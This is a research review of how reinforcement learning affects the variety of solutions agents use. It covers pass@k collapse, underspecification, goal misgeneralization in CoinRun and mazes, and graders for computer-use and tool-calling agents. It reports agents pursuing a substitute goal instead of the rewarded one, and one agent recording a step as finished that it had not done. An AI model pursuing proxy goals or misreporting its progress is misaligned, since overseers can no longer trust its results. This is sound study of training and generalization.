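| Countdown, PPO, steps 50 to 275 | 0.051 → 0.285 | 0.596 → 0.385 (k = 256) |
| Countdown, GRPO, steps 25 to 450 | 0.121 → 0.429 | 0.750 → 0.621 (k = 256) |
| Six math benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.379 → 0.510 | 0.754 → 0.760 (k = 64) |
| Six math benchmarks, OLMo-3 7B | 0.508 → 0.613 | 0.784 → 0.828 (k = 64) |

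PPO is an older policy-gradient method that GRPO derives from. The two Countdown rows start partway through training because the untrained model in the PPO run rarely wrote answers in a valid format. Even the PPO run ended with a higher pass@256 than that untrained model's 0.228.

OLMo-3 is the clearest counterexample, since RL improved its results with both one attempt and 64. Before RL, it had been trained on worked examples and then on preferences between answers. But it also differs from the Qwen model in its base model and data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the result.

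*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight tries is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can't improve its pass@256 and may hurt performance elsewhere. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had not been observed to solve, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL with a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Together, the results indicate that RL commonly lowers pass@k in small and medium-sized models, but that this loss can be avoided.

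### Counting methods instead of solved problems

A folder agent that always uses the menu has a perfect pass@8, because pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, not how many ways it can solve each one. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, to measure that variety. It has five kinds of task, including coloring a graph and choosing ingredients for a snack, and its grader reports both which solution the model reached and whether it is correct. The benchmark measures the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ. If a fraction q_c of the correct answers use solution *c*, this chance is 1 − Σ q_c². An agent that divides its successes equally between the menu and the shortcut scores 0.5, and one that uses the menu for 90% of them scores 0.18.

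Researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on five kinds of task, using three RL methods on each. Every correct solution earned the same reward, yet the variety of solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python tasks, the untrained model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, that number fell to as low as 22.

One of the three methods comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which shows that standard RL optimizes only pass@1. Its alternative, MaxRL, averages over the successful attempts instead of all attempts, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for more. This helped the model keep its ability to solve problems within 32 attempts. On the AMC23 math benchmark, pass@32 was 0.875 for the base model, 0.767 after training with the GRPO variant and 0.850 after MaxRL. But MaxRL gives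 extra weight only to hard problems, not to unusual solutions, and on ModeBench it also narrowed the model's range of solutions.

Leading models also concentrate their answers on a few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of the harder graph problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. d'Aliberti and colleagues had no version of the model from before its RL training, so they can't tell how much of the repetition was caused by RL. The same model found noticeably more solutions to the algebra tasks when they removed hints about the order of operations from the prompt.

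Zhou and Li asked whether a model that stops using a method has lost the ability to use it. They grouped Countdown solutions by their first number and first operation. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, one group begins "4 ×". They used a solver to list every valid solution and measured the share that the model found in 320 tries. That share fell from 0.337 to 0.111 in the PPO run and from 0.467 to 0.268 in the GRPO run.

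They then gave the model the opening of a solution and let it continue. At the end of the PPO run, the model completed a chosen group of solutions 1.8% of the time without the opening and 21.2% of the time with it. When given 28 openings that it had used earlier in training but never in its last 320 tries, it succeeded 52.9% of the time, slightly more often than before. Most of the loss was therefore in starting a method, since the model could still finish one.

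Getting the model to start on a different valid method was hard, though. Asking for one in the prompt raised the share of solutions found by only 0.014. Sampling more didn't recover everything either. The model stopped solving 33 problems between steps 50 and 275, and it didn't solve them even with 2,048 tries each.

Supervised fine-tuning on several solutions per problem preserved much more variety than fine-tuning on one. Zhou and Li trained models on worked Countdown examples and varied only the number of solutions shown for each problem. The model found 47% of the valid solutions to new puzzles when trained on one solution per problem, and 77% when trained on eight.

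### Paying more for rare solutions

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the GRPO advantage so that an unusual correct solution counts for more. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and a larger model from the same family groups them by overall strategy, ignoring differences in wording or algebra. Training multiplies each attempt's advantage by 1/f^α, where *f* is the number of attempts that share its strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.

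In the folder group with five menu attempts, one shortcut and two failures, α = 1 would cut the advantage of each menu attempt from 0.58 to about 0.12 and leave the shortcut's at 0.58. Both methods would then get the same total push, so the shortcut would no longer fall behind merely because it was rare.

The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and compared average pass@k over all values of *k* up to 64. On problems from AIME, a high-school math competition, the original model scored 0.131. GRPO lowered this to 0.116, and the new method raised it to 0.160. The researchers also collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and checked which of the human approaches appeared in 32 attempts. The model trained with the new method matched the original on 16 problems and covered more approaches on the other four. On one geometry problem, it found all five human approaches,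 while the original found two. This check didn't include a GRPO-trained model, so it shows a gain over the original model but doesn't measure how much lost variety the new method restored.

The correction depends on a model's judgment of which strategies are different, and it can't help a method that is missing from the group of eight. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid the second problem by saving one correct example of each solution the model finds and continuing to train on all the examples equally. On AMC23, this *replay* brought pass@32 back up from 0.767 to 0.850.

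### Why fewer methods need not mean poor judgment

Under this mechanism, a working alternative should become rarer when the grader accepts only one path, and the decline should be steepest in agents that began with both methods. An agent rewarded for any valid path should often narrow too, but toward the method it already favored or happened to sample, which may not be the one the task's author recorded. So if a trained agent always uses the menu, its grader may still have accepted the shortcut. Showing that the grader caused this habit would require the two-copy comparison described earlier.

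While the menu works, an agent that always uses it may simply be choosing the method it performs most reliably, and Zhou and Li's results suggest that it could still carry out the shortcut if something prompted it to start. Using a variety of methods also doesn't prove that an agent has judgment. An agent that chose between the menu and the shortcut at random, with equal probability, would get the highest possible diversity score for two methods, but it might still click a grayed-out menu repeatedly.

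d'Aliberti and colleagues did find a practical benefit from variety. They collected correct answers from each model, withdrew an option such as a color or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Among sets of four correct answers, those from the replay-trained model survived more often than those from the model trained with the GRPO variant alone. The difference was about 20 percentage points for graph coloring and 10 for the snack task, but almost nothing for algebra. The models wrote these answers before the option disappeared, so variety served as a kind of insurance and no model had to notice the change.

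If the menu worked in every training task, the agent never saw it grayed out, so training never rewarded any particular response to a grayed-out menu. How the agent responds to one depends on the general rule it learned from the training tasks, which could be "use the menu" or "use whatever creates the folder".

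## Underspecification: why different learned rules earn the same training score

As long as the menu works in every training task, the score doesn't favor "use whatever creates the folder" over "use the menu". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new examples of the kind it trained on. An ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal the problem, because its examples come from the same source as the training data.

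One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of spread and D is the average number of days a person is infectious. You can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Under the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, so a program's forecast depends on arbitrary details such as the values it started from.

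D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the training data favor the wrong rule. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. With underspecification, a sound model would score as well as a flawed one, but training may still produce the flawed one. Both problems can affect agents. A menu-only grader favors the wrong rule, while a grader that accepts both methods doesn't determine which rule the agent learns.

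In research on coding, "underspecification" can also mean that a prompt leaves out requirements. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) finds that models often settle on a single interpretation of such a prompt.

### Fifty copies of one model

To measure underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same settings. They changed only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the model's starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on another image collection. They then ran *stress tests*, which check behavior that the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some used corrupted versions of the ordinary test images, and another, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

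| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The evidence for underspecification is the spread in accuracy between copies, not the large drop in average accuracy, which could simply mean that pixelated images are hard. For ResNet-50, the spread was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and for BiT it was more than eight times as large. The copies had evidently learned different ways to classify images, with differences that didn't show up on the ordinary test. A copy's score on ordinary images was also little help in predicting its score on the corrupted ones.

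The researchers acknowledge that this method can miss underspecification, because it finds only the differences that a new seed produces. If every seed led to the same brittle rule, the copies would behave alike even though a better rule would have earned the same score.

### Call A, then B

Suppose an agent handles returns for many shops. Tool A registers a return and tool B issues the refund. Every shop in the training tasks requires the return first, and its documentation explains this. The agent could learn either of two rules:

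- Call A, then B.
- Read the documentation and work out the order.

Both rules earn full marks on every training task and on any number of new tasks from the same shops. If a new shop needs the refund first, because its return form requires a refund number, the first rule fails and the second succeeds. Only a task with the order reversed can distinguish the two rules, and the reversed-order tests of language agents described later are based on this idea.

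A more generous grader wouldn't distinguish the two rules during training. Both produce the same calls to A and B, so an end-state check, a rubric and an exact-sequence grader would all pass both. Adding tasks that reverse the order would distinguish them. If these made up a fraction *p* of the training tasks, the first rule would earn an average reward of 1 − *p* and the second would still earn 1.

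Even then, the agent might not learn to read. Reading takes an extra step, so a reward that subtracts points for length, like the one in *EnvFactory*, could favor the fixed order when *p* is small. Under GRPO, if the agent already calls A first every time, all its attempts at a reversed task fail and it learns nothing from them. If only one training shop reverses the order, the agent could learn "call A first, except at that shop".

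### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers found the same problem in video games before language agents were common. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used a game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. The levels varied, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves.

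The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran skillfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what training rewarded. Falling into the first pit would have been a different failure, a loss of capability.

The rules "go to the coin", "move right" and "go to the end wall" had all earned the same reward in training. To distinguish "move right" from "go to the end wall", the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right through it every time.

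The success rate alone would have been misleading, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin on the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

CoinRun rewarded the agent for touching the coin, whatever route it took through the obstacles, so it was not a single-path task. The agent still learned a rigid rule, because the coin was in the same place in every level.

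When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. So an agent can fail to learn a better rule even when that rule would earn a somewhat higher reward. The researchers expect agents to favor substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one.

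*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earns. An agent that always runs right has little regret when the coin is at the right-hand end and a lot when it is elsewhere. Training that prioritizes high-regret levels therefore gives the agent more practice where its rule fails, even if such levels are rare. The same approach would find the reversed shop if the possible tasks included one.

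### Learning several solutions to one task

Another approach is to leave the training environment unchanged and teach the agent several ways to succeed in it. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) compares this to crossing a forest. If a tree falls across the shortest path, an agent that knows only that path is stuck, but a person who remembers several can take another.

Their method trains a set of policies, each with a label *z*. A second network looks at a state *s* and guesses which policy reached it, giving the correct label a probability of q(z | s). With five policies, each one receives a bonus proportional to

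log q(z | s) − log(1/5)

which is zero if the network is guessing at random and grows as the policy becomes easier to recognize. A policy gets the bonus only if its total reward is close to the best that ordinary RL achieved. It therefore can't earn the bonus by doing something distinctive but useless.

The researchers trained three simulated robots, each in a single unchanged environment. They then put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint or disabled some of the motors. For each change, they ran every policy once and kept the one with the highest reward. The new method worked at least as well as ordinary RL for every robot and every kind of change, although every method usually failed when the change was large. Ordinary RL with five policies and the same number of trials did worse than the new method, so having five tries doesn't explain the whole gain.

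Their results for a running robot show why the highest training score can be a poor guide. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Force on a joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 |

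Policy 5 was the best under training conditions but second worst at a force of 300, while Policy 3 was the worst in training but the best at 500. A developer who kept only the top scorer in training would have discarded the policies that coped best with these forces.

However, a procedure outside the policies chose which one the robots used, by restarting the task, trying each policy and comparing the rewards. A support agent usually can't test its options this way, for example by issuing five refunds and comparing the results.

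### When the first guess is wrong

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) explain why an agent trained on a limited set of situations should not always repeat its best guess. They trained an agent to label pictures of clothing. A correct label ended the episode. After a wrong label, the agent lost a point and could guess again. The best policy on the training pictures was to give the right answer immediately. On new pictures, the agent sometimes guessed wrong and then repeated the same wrong answer at every step.

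The agent scored higher on new pictures when it tried its most likely label first, then the next most likely, and so on. This process of elimination didn't change its score on the training pictures, where its first guess was always right.

Suppose the agent accurately estimates that a picture has a 0.8 probability of being a shirt and a 0.2 probability of being a coat. If it has 20 guesses and always answers "shirt", it loses an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If it eliminates answers that turn out to be wrong, it loses an average of only 0.2 points, because it makes one mistake in a fifth of cases. If it can't remember its earlier guesses, it should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. That means answering "shirt" two-thirds of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8 points.

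The researchers argue more generally that limited training leaves an agent unsure which of many possible environments it is in. Each failure is evidence about which one it is, so the best policy usually depends on what has happened so far in the attempt. Training that treats the known situations as the only ones leaves out this uncertainty. They also show that adding randomness indiscriminately can fail badly, because an agent should explore more where it is less certain.

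Sometimes the strategy that generalizes worse even earns the higher training score. In another of their examples, a robot must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so reading maps scores higher in training. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would work better there.

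Ghosh and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent has few situations to learn from. On a maze game with only 50 training levels, ordinary RL made the agent steadily worse on new levels, until it did worse than the random policy it had started with. Their own method trained four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, penalized disagreement between them and combined the results. It avoided this decline, and with 200 levels it beat ordinary RL on three of four games and matched it on the fourth.

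A language agent has an advantage over the clothing classifier because it can read its earlier calls and their error messages. It could try the returns tool after the refund tool fails. But if no call failed in training, the agent was never rewarded for doing so. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models that solve problems in text. Its training method accounts for uncertainty about the environment and rewards the model for switching strategies when the results so far count against the current one. On synthetic and mathematical tasks, the method did better than standard RL and used fewer tokens.

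### Equal scores in language models

Small language models provide some of the clearest recent evidence of underspecification. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move the main verb's auxiliary, which is correct English, or to move whichever auxiliary comes first. Every question in the training data fit both rules. But given "My unicorn that can sing does move", the first rule produces "Does my unicorn that can sing move?" and the second produces "Can my unicorn that sing does move?"

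The researchers trained 80 copies of each model and varied the other sentences in the training data, some of which encouraged the correct rule. When 90% of these sentences favored the correct rule, most of the six-layer models scored 100% on a test where the two rules gave different answers, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule from the same kind of data. Even when all the sentences favored the correct rule, some models learned the other one. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently.

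*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses the same kind of test for sequences of brackets. A model can check that the brackets are nested correctly, or only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The sequence ")(" passes the second check but not the first. On a test made of such sequences, a model that learned nesting scores 100% and one that learned to count scores 0%.

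Even if training prefers the simplest rule that fits the data, that rule can be wrong. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) shows why. Suppose a model must recognize strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and it trains on strings of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" is perfect on every training string but rejects 000111. Likewise, "call A, then B" is simpler than "read the documentation and work out the order", so a preference for simplicity could favor the rigid rule.

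More varied training data can change which rule a model learns, even if all the candidate rules still fit the data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on patterns in which each token could play different roles. In some runs, each token kept the same role throughout training, and the test then reversed the roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, while models with a larger vocabulary passed. Memorizing each token's role would have worked in training for both, but the larger vocabulary required more memorization. Similarly, an agent that trains with hundreds of pairs of tools might find it easier to learn to read the documentation than to memorize each pair's order, even if that order never changes.

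### One path per task, or the same path in every task

"Single-path" training can mean that the grader accepts only one path within each task, or that the right path stays much the same between tasks. These are separate conditions, and they have different effects on which rule the agent learns.

| | Same rule works in every task | Right path must be worked out each time |
|---|---|---|
| **One path accepted per task** | Every shop needs the return first | Each shop's documentation sets a different order |
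| **Many paths accepted per task** | CoinRun with the coin always at the right | CoinRun with the coin in random places |

Suppose each shop has four tools that work in only one order, and the order varies at random between shops. There are 24 possible orders, so an agent that memorized one would succeed in about 4% of tasks. To do better, it has to use the documentation, even under an exact-sequence grader. In CoinRun with a fixed coin, by contrast, the agent had many acceptable routes and still didn't need to look for the coin.

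Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, came close to testing this distinction on language models. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. A search program solved the training puzzles and recorded one expert action for each position. The models learned to reproduce that action from a prompt that listed the commands as "up", "down", "left" and "right".

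The researchers then renamed the commands, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and explained the new names in the prompt. A Qwen model that had solved 98% of the original puzzles solved none of these. To find out why, they tested it on a version where the prompt gave the new names but the game accepted only the old ones, and it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the command names in the prompt, which had never changed during training.

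In another run, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and explained in the prompt what the words meant. Each position still had only one recorded action. The table shows the share of puzzles the Qwen model solved.

| Training | Original commands | Renamed commands | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command names | 98% | 0% | 19% |
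| Varied command names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| Varied names and written reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |

The varied names almost eliminated the failure, although the number of accepted actions stayed the same. This is good evidence that sameness across tasks had caused the failure. The experiment didn't include a version that accepted several actions per position, so it can't show whether accepting more actions would also have helped.

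As the last column shows, varied names taught the model to read the names but not to solve harder puzzles, because every training puzzle still had one box on a small grid. Written reasoning helped more with the harder puzzles. Variety therefore seems to teach an agent to pay attention to whatever varies, and an agent trained on many command names may still be rigid about something else. It can also learn a new shortcut, such as using the length of the documentation to decide the order if every shop with long documentation happens to need the refund first.

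Lin and colleagues also trained a model by RL, giving full reward only when it matched the expert's action. It solved 55–76% of the puzzles whose commands had been renamed, so giving full reward for only one action doesn't always make a model ignore its instructions. But this model had first trained briefly on written reasoning, which may explain much of its flexibility.

Adding tasks is not enough if they all share the same rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts in one environment, adding tasks under fixed rules, and building environments with new rules. Ten thousand more refunds at shops that all require the return first would only add tasks, and "call A, then B" would pass every one.

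Varied tasks that each accept only one path can teach an agent to plan without teaching it to recover when a plan fails. An agent that works out the right order at each shop has learned to read the situation, but it may never have earned a reward for using a second route after the first one failed.

### What pretraining adds

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned everything from the game, a language model already knows a lot from *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It has probably read thousands of manuals that explain which step comes first, so "read the documentation" may be an easy rule for it to adopt, even if the reward doesn't favor that rule.

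Lin and colleagues found that further training can undo this advantage. Early in fine-tuning, their models mostly used the renamed commands as instructed, but this ability declined rapidly as training continued on prompts with fixed names. The narrow training replaced the flexible rule the models had learned in pretraining with the rigid one. Keeping the model close to its original state during training helped somewhat, but less than varying the names.

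What RL can achieve also depends on how far pretraining has gone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied the same RL to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages. The earliest versions barely improved at math problems, even when the rewards were correct. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some of the most developed versions reached high accuracy even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement had to come from what was already in the model and the questions. Similarly, an agent might become better at reading documentation during training that never specifically rewarded that skill.

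But pretraining doesn't determine which rule a model will use. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The copies were all 96.0–96.5% accurate, but on a stress test they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a copy's choices and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

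Earlier training can also leave preferences that later training doesn't remove. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to find one colored shape in a maze, then trained many of them again on another. When choosing between two objects, the agents still valued features of their first target, even if the second target shared none of those features. If both targets were red, for example, the agents learned to value the second target's shape less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences significantly.

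These agents had no pretraining on text, so we can't infer from them how strong the effect is in language models. It is also hard to predict which rule an agent will learn. Brown and Young found that shape usually guided their agents more than color, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

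## Controlled comparisons of reward rules

Theory doesn't settle which rule an agent will learn, so researchers have to train agents under different rewards and compare the results. Most of these comparisons either vary how strictly the grader holds the agent to one reference or change other parts of training along with the reward. The desktop-agent study by Wu and colleagues, the source of the folder example, comes closest to the two-copy experiment. It changes the number of accepted actions while keeping the starting model, recorded tasks and training algorithm the same.

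### One accepted action or several

The agent in this study sees screenshots of a desktop computer. At each step it writes reasoning, a list of subtasks and an action. An action has a type, such as a click or a key press, and may include a screen position or a text value. Training uses only recorded screens. A program scores each action the agent proposes, but the action is never executed.

To build sets of valid actions, the researchers had a larger model propose five actions for each recorded screen. They removed duplicates, and human annotators kept the actions that would move the task forward. The annotators reviewed 11,000 screens in about 120 hours, or roughly 40 seconds per screen. The sets are incomplete, since they may lack working methods the larger model didn't propose.

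A matching score then compares the agent's action with a valid one:

score = (10 × type + 5 × position + 4 × value) / (sum of the weights that apply)

Type is 1 if the two actions are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Position is 1 near the center of the target and at least 0.5 anywhere inside it. Outside the target, it falls from 0.5 with distance. Value is 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for a partial one. The action reward is the highest score the agent's action gets against any action in the set.

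If the only reference for creating a folder is a right-click on an empty part of the window, an agent that presses the hotkey instead scores 0, because the type is wrong and there is no position to compare. A right-click that misses the target by 100 units scores (10 + 5 × 0.30) / 15, or about 0.77, well above the working hotkey. If the reference set also contains the hotkey, the hotkey scores 14/14 = 1 and ranks first.

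The main comparison started with a 2-billion-parameter model that had already gone through *distillation*, in which a larger teacher model corrects a smaller model's own attempts. The teacher could see whichever valid action was closest to each attempt, so the small model hadn't learned from one fixed method per screen. The researchers then trained this model using GRPO with different rewards and tested the resulting models on three benchmarks. ScreenSpot-Pro asks the model to point at a named item in a screenshot. OSWorld and Lite-Bench contain multi-step tasks on a live computer. The scores are percentages, averaged over five runs.

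| Reward used after the checkpoint | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld | Lite-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.50 | 11.56 | 55.88 |
| One accepted action | 42.37 | 6.56 | 52.94 |
| Several accepted actions | 42.69 | 11.84 | 60.58 |
| One accepted action, plus a planning reward | 42.50 | 8.13 | 59.20 |
| Several accepted actions, plus a planning reward | 43.13 | 13.24 | 63.13 |

Training with a reward that accepted only one action lowered the agent's OSWorld score by more than two-fifths. Accepting several actions left the score almost unchanged, with a gain of 0.28 points that could easily be chance. On Lite-Bench, accepting one action lowered the score by about 3 points, and accepting several raised it by nearly 5. This is good evidence that a reward that rejects valid actions can damage an agent. The evidence that accepting several actions improves an agent comes mostly from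 Lite-Bench, where some test tasks belong to the same workflow families as the training tasks.

The ScreenSpot-Pro score of the agent trained with one accepted action barely changed, so the agent could still find things on a screen. Its performance fell only on tasks that required a series of choices. The reward may have taught the agent to avoid methods that work, but a general decline in its choices would produce the same results.

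The same kind of reward did not harm a weaker starting model. In another run, the researchers first used SFT on recorded actions, which lowered the original model's OSWorld score from 6.04% to 3.25%. GRPO with one accepted action then raised the OSWorld score to 3.77% and the Lite-Bench score from 37.96% to 42.65%. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a single-reference grader most harms an agent that already knows several methods. But SFT had also cut the model's pointing score by almost 9 points, so the two starting models differed in more than their range of methods.

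The harm may also depend on the *KL penalty*, which many RL methods use to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. Wu and colleagues set theirs to zero. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this penalty is critical under *partial verifiability*, when several actions are correct but the grader accepts only the recorded one. If the grader wrongly marks the hotkey as a failure, the penalty limits how far training can lower the hotkey's probability. *GUI-Libra* also shrinks the updates from failed attempts, since some of the actions marked as failures may be valid.

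Yang and colleagues checked each training step against one recorded action, yet their 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models beat the models they started from by 15.6% and 12.2% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Their recipe also included newly filtered data and a different form of SFT, so the gains can't all be attributed to the RL stage. Still, the result makes it doubtful that training against a single reference must lower an agent's performance on live tasks. A KL penalty might have prevented some of the OSWorld loss in the other study.

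### Better choices without more variety

The planning reward in the table is separate from the number of accepted actions. A 32-billion-parameter model compares the agent's list of subtasks with the recent screenshots and gives the list one of five scores from 0 to 1. If the screenshots show that the agent is stuck, the list should score below 0.5 unless it includes both the problem and a possible way out. The agent is therefore rewarded directly for noting trouble in writing, but it doesn't have to carry out the correction.

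On OSWorld, accepting several actions added 5.3 points without the planning reward and 5.1 points with it. The planning reward added about 1.5 points in either case. The effects of the two changes therefore seem almost independent there, with most of the gain coming from accepting more actions. The effects overlapped more on Lite-Bench, where the planning reward added 6.3 points when the grader accepted one action but only 2.6 when it accepted several.

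Wu and colleagues also measured variety by sampling eight actions on each of 50 recorded screens that had more than one valid action. The share of sampled actions that were valid was 57.25% at the checkpoint and 63.75% after GRPO with both rewards. The average number of different valid actions per screen was 0.66 both times. The researchers take this to rule out a collapse onto fewer methods.

The same figures imply that the agent had very little variety to begin with. An average of 0.66 over 50 screens means 33 different valid actions. If 63.75% of the samples were valid, at least 32 screens must have produced a valid action, so at most one screen could have produced a second. At the checkpoint, at most four screens could have. The trained agent therefore found a working action on more screens, but it almost always repeated that action in all eight attempts. This agrees with Lochab and colleagues'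 argument that an agent comes to use fewer methods even when every correct one earns the reward.

Wu and colleagues didn't measure variety for the agent trained with one accepted action, so we can't tell whether its OSWorld score fell because it had abandoned alternatives or because it chose worse actions overall. The multi-solution reward also included more human-checked information, which might have helped even if the number of accepted actions had no effect on rigidity.

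One example shows an agent repeating itself on a task to change the font throughout a document. After SFT alone, the 2-billion-parameter model recorded "select all text" as finished without having selected anything, then clicked the same toolbar item for 15 steps. The version trained with both rewards pressed Ctrl+A, checked the status bar to confirm it had selected all 736 words, and finished in five steps. In an audit of a 30-billion-parameter model trained by the same method, however, loops of repeated actions still accounted for 35.2% of the remaining failures.

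The experiment is also small. Its main agent fails most OSWorld tasks, and in training it sees only three screens at a time. It gets no live practice, where a bad choice could lead to a new situation. Neither agent faced a planted obstacle, such as a grayed-out menu. The comparison isolates the effect of the accepted actions on task success better than any other, but it measures judgment only indirectly.

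### Partial credit for matching one reference

In tool calling, researchers have mostly compared strict and lenient ways of matching a model's call to the same reference. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if the output has the right format and its tool name and arguments all match the recorded call, and 0 otherwise. The arguments can be in any order.

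*ToolRL* instead counts how much of the call matches. For a reference call with three arguments, the maximum is 5 points: 1 for the tool's name, 1 for the set of argument names and 1 for each correct value. The program then converts the total to a scale from −3 to 3:

reward = 6 × (points earned / maximum points) − 3

In *MATCH*, a call earns 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if its argument names are right, and a final 0.3 if the values are also right.

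Suppose the reference call is a $40 refund on order 1182 with the reason "damaged". The table compares it with a mistaken refund of $400 and with a return for the same order and reason. In the kettle example, that return triggers the correct refund automatically.

| Agent's call | All or nothing | *ToolRL* (−3 to 3) | *MATCH* (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Refund $400 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
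| Register a return | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both partial-credit rewards give a higher score to a refund that is ten times too large than to a valid return, because they award partial credit only to attempts that use the reference method. Comparing these rewards can show how much feedback an agent needs, but not what happens when the grader accepts more paths.

The results on strictness seem contradictory at first. *ToolRL* trained three small models with four versions of its reward, from the most detailed partial credit to all-or-nothing matching, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls. The strictest version lowered the overall score from 46.2% to 36.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 44.1% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell only from 53.0% to 51.4%.

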